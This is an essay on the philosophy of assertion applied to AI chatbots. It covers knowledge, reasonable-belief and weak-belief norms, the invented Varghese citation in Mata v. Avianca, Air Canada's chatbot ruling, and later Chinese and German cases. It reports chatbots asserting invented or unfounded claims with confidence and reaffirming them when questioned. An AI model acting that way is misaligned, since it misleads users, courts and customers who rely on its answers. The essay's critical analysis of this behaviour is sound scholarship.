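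Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that a speaker should assert only what she knows. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a natural reply to an assertion, since someone who asks it assumes that the speaker knows. It would also explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. He also argues that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets can fairly object if a friend, going only by the odds, tells her flatly that it has lost.

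Jennifer Lackey's norm requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she says, and that she say it at least partly for that reason. Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, meets this norm without believing her lesson. In another of Lackey's cases, a paediatrician has studied the evidence and concluded that vaccines don't cause autism. His daughter then develops autism soon after a vaccination, and in his grief he stops believing what the evidence supports. When parents ask, he still tells them there is no link. He doesn't know this, because he no longer believes it, but he seems to be saying what he should.

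Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that all these norms are too strict. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can answer, "He'll bring Indian." Similarly, if Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and nobody else has more than one, "It'll be Claire" is a fine answer to who will win, although her chance is only one in four. They propose that people should say the strongest thing they believe about the question, and by a belief they mean a best guess, which balances the chance of being right against how much the listener would learn from it.

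They reply that "How do you know?" is often a natural question, but not always. If Liam admits that he doesn't know, and then answers because Mark presses him for what he thinks, it would be bizarre for Mark to ask how he knows. They add that "Are you sure?" is a normal response to an assertion, whereas "Do you think that?" sounds odd or aggressive. This suggests that listeners take the speaker's belief for granted, but not her knowledge.

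Mandelkern and Dorst also have an answer to the sentence about the rain. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds just as bad, so a norm that explained all such sentences would have to forbid people from saying anything they wouldn't bet their lives on. They suggest instead that a speaker must act as if she were certain when she asserts something. They admit they can't explain why there should be such a rule.

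Most of their examples are predictions or quiz answers, where everyone can see that the speaker is guessing. They accept that some settings call for more accuracy. A witness under oath shouldn't say whatever he happens to think, and a speaker who isn't sure the bank is open shouldn't say "It's open" to someone who urgently needs to get there. By the same reasoning, a language model that guesses on a test with no penalty for mistakes is doing what a game-show contestant should do, but it shouldn't guess in legal research.

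### Which norms the invented cases broke

The statement that *Varghese* is a real case breaks the truth norm, and so also the knowledge norm. It breaks Lackey's norm because ChatGPT had no good grounds for it. The original citation was also a poor guess. Claire is the best guess because she has far more tickets than anyone else, but a made-up case name has hardly any chance of matching a real decision, and ChatGPT could have answered that it had no such case.

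The later reassurance is harder to classify. By then the conversation contained a detailed citation, and most cases that legal texts cite with a court, year and page number are real, so "yes" may have been the more likely answer given the conversation. But the only evidence for it was the model's own earlier output, which a reasonable person would not count as independent support.

Schwartz testified that he never imagined ChatGPT could make cases up. If he was sincere, he met the requirement of belief, and he might have been entitled to mention *Varghese* to a friend. But American federal rules require a lawyer's claims in a court filing to rest on a reasonable inquiry, which is close to Lackey's norm. LoDuca's trust in a colleague of more than 25 years may have been understandable at first, but Avianca's reply was a defeater. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different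 if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after that reply. He treated their persistence as worse than the original mistake, which the truth norm alone can't explain.

Suppose there had been a real decision called *Varghese*, with that number and on that point, and ChatGPT had produced the reference by chance. ChatGPT came close to this with *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the Supreme Court did decide in 1996. But the invented *Varghese* opinion cites it with the wrong court and year, and in a discussion of bankruptcy, which the real decision doesn't mention.

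| Norm | What a speaker may assert | "*Varghese* is a real case" | The same answer, true by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Only what is true | Breaks the norm | Meets the norm |
| Reasonable belief | Only what it is reasonable for her to believe, and partly for that reason | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm |
| Knowledge | Only what she knows | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm |
| Weak belief | Her best guess, with a higher standard where accuracy matters more | Breaks the norm in a court filing | Breaks the norm in a court filing |

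A defender of the truth norm can still criticise an answer that is true only by luck. A driver who closes his eyes at a junction where the light happens to be green has not run a red light, but he has driven recklessly. A speaker with no evidence is reckless in the same way, because she has no reason to think that what she says is true. This reply is fair, but it brings back the demand for evidence as a rule about responsible speech. In practice, relying on evidence is the only way to try to follow the truth norm, for chatbots as well as people.

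The norms also differ over false statements made on good evidence. Suppose a publisher mistakenly prints a case in an official series of law reports, and a lawyer finds it there. Under Lackey's norm, she may cite it. Williamson would say that citing it breaks his norm, but that she has a good excuse.

### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit in a 1986 essay, republished as the book *On Bullshit* in 2005. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers so that the audience will think he is a patriot.

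In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a language model misperceives something, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way. They call speech soft bullshit if it shows no concern for truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

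DeVilling traces the problem to training on human preferences. By his definition, a statement is bullshit when its confidence depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence, so there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. In one of his transcripts, a user asks for the current time in Tokyo and the model answers 3:47 pm. When the user points out that the model has no access to real-time data, it apologises and admits that it could not have known.

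DeVilling suggests dividing an answer's expressed confidence by the strength of the evidence for it. A result near 1 means that the wording suits the evidence. If "*Varghese* is a real case" scored 1 for confidence and 0.05 for evidence, the result would be 20. He concedes that measuring the evidence remains difficult, so the ratio is an aim rather than a usable test for now. His title, *The Polite Liar*, also fits poorly with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, since a liar must have some view about what is true.

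One reply to the charge of bullshit is that only an agent can be indifferent to truth. A calculator has no concern for truth, but nobody calls its sums bullshit. This is a problem for a definition that requires only a lack of concern. DeVilling's definition avoids it, because nobody trained the calculator to make a good impression. The dispute then becomes an empirical one about what training rewards, which researchers can study without deciding whether a model cares about anything. The lawyers in *Mata* fit Frankfurt's description more easily, since LoDuca swore to the truth of a document that he had read for its flow.

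The other reply is that training for accuracy gives a model something like an aim at truth. Accuracy affects the reward when raters notice it or a program checks the answer, so DeVilling overstates the case in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. The method of Damani and colleagues also rewards honest statements of confidence. But a rater who doesn't look up a citation will score an invented one as highly as a real one. The charge that models are indifferent to truth is therefore more plausible for an answer about an obscure court decision, given without looking anything up, than for an arithmetic answer.

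A researcher could test this by asking a model whether each of a hundred real cases and a hundred invented ones exists, using the same format for all of them. If the model answered "yes" equally often for both groups, its answer would not depend on whether a case existed. Some models would probably do better than that, given the features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names.

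### What people expect of speakers and machines

Philosophers have mostly argued about norms of assertion from their own sense of what sounds right, but Markus Kneer has tested other people's judgments. In a 2021 study, he gave 1,091 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan short stories about a speaker and asked whether the speaker should make a particular claim. In all three countries, people tended to accept claims that were false or that the speaker didn't know to be true, as long as the speaker had good reason to believe them. This supports Lackey's norm over the truth and knowledge norms, at least as a description of how people judge assertions.

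Kneer also studied machines in "Can a Robot Lie?" (2021), which compared judgements of a human and a robot that made the same deceptive statement. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive. They called its statement a lie about as readily as the human's and blamed it about as much. This suggests that people carry some of their expectations of human speakers over to machines. However, a fictional robot's deliberate deception is quite different from a chatbot's unfounded answer to a lawyer, and the study does not establish how much evidence people think a chatbot needs.

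*AI Assertion*, a PhilEvents call for papers for a June 2025 conference in Graz, still listed as a question whether we expect similar things of AI speakers and people. An experiment closer to *Mata* would have a legal assistant give a citation in one story and a chatbot give the same citation in another. It could also vary whether the citation was true and whether the speaker had looked it up.

### Certifying a claim or answering "undetermined"

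A developer can hold a system to a stricter standard than people hold one another. Jülich proposes that a system in a high-stakes field must either certify a claim or answer "Undetermined". He takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that one could assert a mathematical statement only with a proof. Nobody has proved that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, or that it doesn't, so a follower of Brouwer asserts neither. Jülich places his rule closer to norms of justified assertion than to Williamson's knowledge norm. It is stricter than Lackey's norm in one respect, because the system must show its grounds as well as have them.

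In his worked example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a fictional minister is corrupt. The chatbot calculates a range for the strength of the evidence and may assert the charge only if the whole range is at or above 0.7. The first newspaper reports produce a range of 0.42 to 0.81, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined" and gives the reason. An ordinary system might have reduced the same reports to a single score of 0.73 and called the charge likely. Once a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the charge. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the range had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.29, the chatbot could have denied the charge.

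Under this rule, ChatGPT could not have vouched for *Varghese*, even if it had been highly confident. A system connected to court records might have shown that the case did not exist. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it found no party of that name since electronic filing began there in 2010. Certifying what a real case decided is harder, because someone has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the lawyer's point.

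The rule withholds some useful answers. Suppose a system would answer 80 of 100 legal questions correctly without the rule, and can certify 50 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Under the rule, it answers "Undetermined" to the other 49 questions, withholding 30 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. An invented case in a court filing easily does that much harm, but a wrong answer may not when someone only wants a rough idea of her rights before calling a lawyer.

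Jülich accepts that too many undetermined answers could drive frustrated users back to chatbots that have no such rule. People whose records are sparse or poor might also get more undetermined answers, and so face delays or extra scrutiny. A company could lower its rate of undetermined answers by narrowing the questions its system covers, so he wants outsiders to be able to audit these settings. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, since the records behind it may be wrong.

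An undetermined answer also helps a user only if the user acts on it. Schwartz knew of free websites that display decisions by citation. He entered the citation for *Varghese*, found nothing, and presented the case to the court anyway.

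## Air Canada's chatbot and who made the assertion

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed a last-minute flight to Toronto for his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Hong and Foster's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* reports that the chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced fare before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later. The airline's web page contradicted the chatbot, and Air Canada refused to pay. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

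Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In February 2024 it awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). In *Mata*, LoDuca had signed the filing that contained ChatGPT's inventions, so he had clearly asserted them. It is harder to say who asserted that Moffatt could claim his refund later.

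### The airline's argument

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, quotes his reply that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website and the airline is responsible for everything there. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on another page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

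Moffatt won because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed him a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate representation, and he lost money by reasonably relying on it. A person can be responsible for a statement without having made it, as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite. But misrepresentation requires a representation, and Lerners, another law firm, describes this one as Air Canada's, made through the chatbot.

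Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have returned sentences that staff had written in advance. If so, the airline asserted them just as it asserted the text on any other page of its website. It is less clear who asserts a sentence that a language model has generated and no one at the company has read.

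### Later rulings

In June 2025 a user in China asked a language-model app about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The app then output a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, along with a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. City News Service reports that the app's replies acknowledged the mistake only when the user presented official admissions documents.

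The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not regard AI as a legal subject, or as able to act as the developer's agent or representative. The promise therefore did not express the developer's intention, so it did not bind the developer. The false information alone did not make the developer liable either, because Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and ask whether the provider was at fault. Providers that could show clear warnings and reasonable safeguards, such as retrieval, have so far defended themselves successfully.

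Both decisions depended partly on whether the company had taken reasonable care, so they conflict less than they seem to. The statements also differed, because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about matters like fares, whereas the Chinese developer had not set up its app to offer compensation.

German courts have disagreed about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for summaries that tied two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* adds that the linked sources contained none of these claims. Google argued that users could check the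 sources, much as Air Canada had pointed to its other page, but the court found that the summaries read as self-contained statements. Google announced an appeal and then settled.

A Berlin court took the opposite view in June, when a perfume company objected to summaries that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. The court regarded AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements. In September the Regional Court of Aachen agreed with the Munich court. Google's AI Mode had linked a serious criminal allegation and court proceedings to a doctor who had recently left his post. The proceedings were real, but they involved another former professor. Google can still challenge the Aachen order, and no higher court has ruled on the question.

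The difference may be that the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other websites said, whereas the summaries in Munich and Aachen made connections that no source had made. Someone who objects to an accurate summary can complain to the people who wrote the pages, but a connection that exists only in the summary has no other author. Holding Google responsible for it means attributing to the company a statement that presumably nobody there foresaw.

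### Speaking through a chatbot

People and companies often make assertions through someone else, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Philip Nickel applied the idea to machines in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour, and he is responsible for the request she makes. Nickel thought that responsibility for artificial speech similarly lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

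Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that a typical chatbot conversation has no clear counterpart to the father. A person chose the words of a station announcement such as "Please mind the gap", while an algorithm generates a chatbot's answer without direct human involvement. Williams and Bayne accept that a better case, from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, might count as proxy assertion. In it, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. But this covers only organisations that have endorsed a system's outputs in advance.

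A company can endorse outputs in advance without foreseeing each one. An airline's press officer improvises too, and her answers about fares commit the airline because it gave her the job of answering such questions. If she announced that the airline would pay off every passenger's mortgage, few people would hold it to that. By this standard, what matters is whether the company put the speaker forward to deal with that subject. The answer about the 90 days would therefore be Air Canada's assertion even if a language model had generated it, but the promise of 100,000 yuan would not be the developer's.

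The standard is much less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot. Providers commonly warn in their terms of service that answers may be wrong, which is the opposite of endorsing them, so it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI asserted through ChatGPT that *Varghese* was a real case. The Munich court avoided this problem by considering how the summary read to the public. But that approach could make any fluent answer the company's assertion, even one it has disclaimed.

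In Moffatt's case, proxy assertion also has the odd implication that Air Canada asserted something its own policy page denied and perhaps nobody at the airline believed. This does not refute the idea, because a shop can mistakenly advertise a price that nobody there believes is correct, and it has still put that price forward for customers to rely on.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a more serious difficulty, in an argument that Williams and Bayne adopt. Someone who reads out a company's script is a conduit, and only the company makes an assertion. A press officer who interprets the company's policy makes her own assertion about what that policy is, and people can criticise her if she gets it wrong. If a chatbot is a conduit, like a talking clock, the proxy theory leaves out how much the chatbot contributes to its answers. If it is more like the press officer, it must itself be capable of assertion,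 a capacity the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the chatbot itself would need

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) sorts theories of assertion into four broad groups, which define assertion by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that accompany it. The table applies one theory from each group to a fare chatbot that runs on a language model.

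| Assertion is defined by | Example of a requirement | Fare chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | The speaker is subject to rules about what she may assert | Disputed, since people judge its answers by such rules but it may not be able to follow them |
| Effects | The utterance leads hearers to believe something | Passes if customers believe its answers |
| Causes | The utterance comes from a belief or an intention | Depends on whether its internal states are similar enough to beliefs and intentions |
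| Commitments | The speaker becomes answerable for the truth of what she says | Fails if being answerable means having something to lose |

Machine speech can therefore count as assertion on one conception but not on another. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, holds a commitment view, on which a speaker who asserts something commits herself to its truth. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats the answer as relative to a framework. Cappelen and Dever suggest stripping existing theories of features peculiar to humans until they fit machines, and find Williamson's knowledge norm a tempting place to start. Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work, since someone would have to develop the revised theory and show that it was better than the existing ones.

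Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, propose two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to represent how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the descriptive requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be likely text. Further training for correctness, or for agreement with supplied documents, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still cannot assert, because nobody can sanction it.

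### Whether correction is a sanction

In the sense Williams and Bayne report, sanctioning a speaker involves more than objecting to what she says. People must keep track of her credibility, she must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for her.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is wrong, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to its credibility. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a model. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its reputation, but hardly anyone would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

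Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not obviously sanction it. The Chinese app withdrew its claim about the campus when the user produced the documents, but nothing shows that conceding had any bad consequence for it. A system with memory could record that this user had caught it in an error about universities and hedge its answers in later conversations. That would make it sensitive to its reputation for longer, but it would not obviously turn the correction into a sanction.

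A low reward in retraining need not be bad for the model, although developers' talk of rewards and penalties makes retraining look more like punishment. The changed weights may also serve millions of users who had nothing to do with the correction. Air Canada was promising a repair when it said it would update its chatbot, and the sanction was the $650.88 that the airline paid.

The most contestable requirement is that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn do not define interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its environment, to have them. Air Canada is an awkward case because it isn't conscious, yet customers can punish it by flying with someone else, and most people would say that it makes assertions. One could reply that its owners and staff are the ones who care. If the airline itself counts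 as caring because it acts to protect its revenue, a software agent that acted to protect its own rating would have a similar claim.

On Brandom's account, a speaker's commitments depend on the score that other people keep, so it might seem that users can turn a chatbot into an asserter by treating it as one. Schlangen (2025), in a keynote that quotes Brandom, adds that a commitment must have consequences when it is broken. These can range from other people's annoyance to the loss of freedom. Users do get annoyed with chatbots, but Moffatt pursued the airline to get his money back.

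*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A system can produce sentences that fit the rules of a practice without taking part in justifying, challenging and repairing what people say. The provider then has to take on any "commitments" the system makes, as the tribunal required of Air Canada. According to the paper, a system would come closer to meaningful language use if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections. On this view, correction in conversation is a step towards participation even if it doesn't punish the system.

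### Partial assertion and make-believe

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to insist that an utterance either is or isn't an assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is a borderline case. She may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea of what her listener knows or what it means to lose credibility. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what a child's first hesitant steps are to walking.

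Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of abilities. Chatbots can defend and explain their answers, retract them, and switch between informing, asking and telling stories. Some of their internal states resemble beliefs. For example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions of internal activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence that models can reason about what other people think is weaker, and Williams and Bayne call this ability brittle at best.

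The self-calibrating thermometer is a test case for the theory because it responds to its reputation as much as some chatbots do. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly everything else on the list, such as the ability to explain a reading or switch to asking a question. They think the reluctance to call it a proto-asserter would weaken if engineers gave it these abilities.

Green and Michel object that assertion doesn't come in degrees, and doubt that anyone can perform part of a promise or a bet. Their objection is strongest where assertion has consequences. If a ticket clerk tells a traveller something, the traveller can demand that the airline stand by it, and it is unclear what half of that entitlement would be. Still, the theory of proto-assertion is about a speaker's abilities, which clearly develop by degrees, and adults can decide separately who must make up for a toddler's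 mistake. The theory explains why people hesitate over a chatbot's answer, but doesn't settle whether the airline owes a refund.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning because no speaker with intentions produced them. He thinks users engage in make-believe. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a therapist. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded. Mallory instead compares the secretary to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death without believing that anybody has died.

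Make-believe can also convey facts. A guide who places the town of Crotone in the arch of the Italian boot invites her listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. According to Mallory, using a pocket calculator involves a similar pretence. People treat its marks as answers, and they learn from them because the marks reliably match the right results. On this view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a listener can still learn from it when the film is on.

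Williams and Bayne reply that Mallory recognises no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, although only the chatbot comes close to a speaker's abilities. Moffatt's case raises another problem. If he was pretending that a helpful employee had told him about the 90 days, that would explain how he understood the text, but a pretended employee cannot give anyone a real right to a refund. Mallory could say that the right comes from the airline because it supplied a misleading prop, just as the publisher of a careless map may owe something to a lost driver. He would then need to explain the company's responsibility in addition to the make-believe.

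### Cooperation with the listener

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari bases a different objection on what speakers owe each other. He reserves "assertion" for speech that transmits knowledge by giving one's word in a joint inquiry. This requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. Such a speaker has discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. Almotahari argues that in a joint project, this respect creates an obligation to return it, so someone who accepts another's cooperation and gives none back is free riding.

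A user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is generating its answer doesn't owe it an apology or an explanation, as she would owe a friend if she walked away while the friend was in mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for the user, since she would otherwise have had to return it. He suggests this is because disrespect can make people feel small and even harm them, whereas present-day models aren't vulnerable in this way.

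Even if a customer owes a chatbot nothing, it may not follow that the chatbot lacks respect for her. A system might reliably give her goal proper weight, as a considerate clerk would, and still be incapable of being hurt, in which case she would owe it nothing. Almotahari would deny that the system had the same attitude as the clerk, because in people that attitude creates a claim to respect in return. But it is hard to see why the customer's knowledge of the refund policy should depend on whether her informant could be offended. He accepts that models may transmit knowledge in some other way, as animals do with reliable signals, so his argument concerns the kind of speech involved and does not show that users learn nothing.

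### The responsibility gap

If the chatbot can't be an asserter and no company vouches for the answer, there may be no one to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can no longer predict or control what they do. Nickel allows for the same possibility with the phrase "or with nobody at all".

Courts resolved a similar problem with older machines by treating them as tools. McCarthy Tétrault cites an American case in which a court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, and a Canadian judgment that companies do not avoid liability by automating their actions. The reasoning was that the necessary intention comes from people's programming and use of the computer. This reasoning fits a language model less well than a program that applies renewal rules somebody wrote, because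 nobody programmed the model's particular sentence. That is why the Hangzhou court could find no intention to pay behind the promise.

However, responsibility does not require intention. A company can be careless in choosing, testing or supervising a chatbot without intending any of its answers, and that was enough for Moffatt to win. Cases are harder when everyone has taken reasonable care, or when a user runs a freely available model on her own laptop and believes its answer. She may then have to bear the loss herself. But people also bear losses from misread maps and honest mistakes, so an uncompensated loss does not by itself prove a gap in responsibility. Matthias's argument is more troubling when a company has profited from deploying a system whose behavior it could not predict.

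### Support without an asserter

Whether anyone has asserted a claim is separate from whether the claim has good support. If Lean's kernel accepts a model's proof before anyone has read or published the statement, and the formal statement is faithful, the theorem has excellent support, though perhaps nobody has asserted it. A closed-book answer that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama may also have good support, whether or not the chatbot or its developer vouches for it.

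If the chatbot's answer about the 90 days was Air Canada's assertion, the airline stood behind a claim that its own policy contradicted. Moffatt had someone to hold responsible, but that did not make the claim any better supported. A policy page that a program had copied correctly from the current rules would have been a better guide to the refund, even if no one had approved it.

The two questions affect each other. If Air Canada gave Moffatt its word, on the assurance view of testimony he had a reason to believe the answer. Liability can also give a company a financial reason to improve its chatbot. If an airline's chatbot misinformed one customer in 1,000, and each of them recovered the $650.88 that Moffatt did, the errors would cost the airline about 65 cents per customer. Any check that removed the errors for less than that would save it money. But few people take an airline to a tribunal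 over a fare. If only one in twenty misinformed customers did so, the errors would cost about 3 cents per customer, and a check that cost 10 cents per customer would cost more than it saved.
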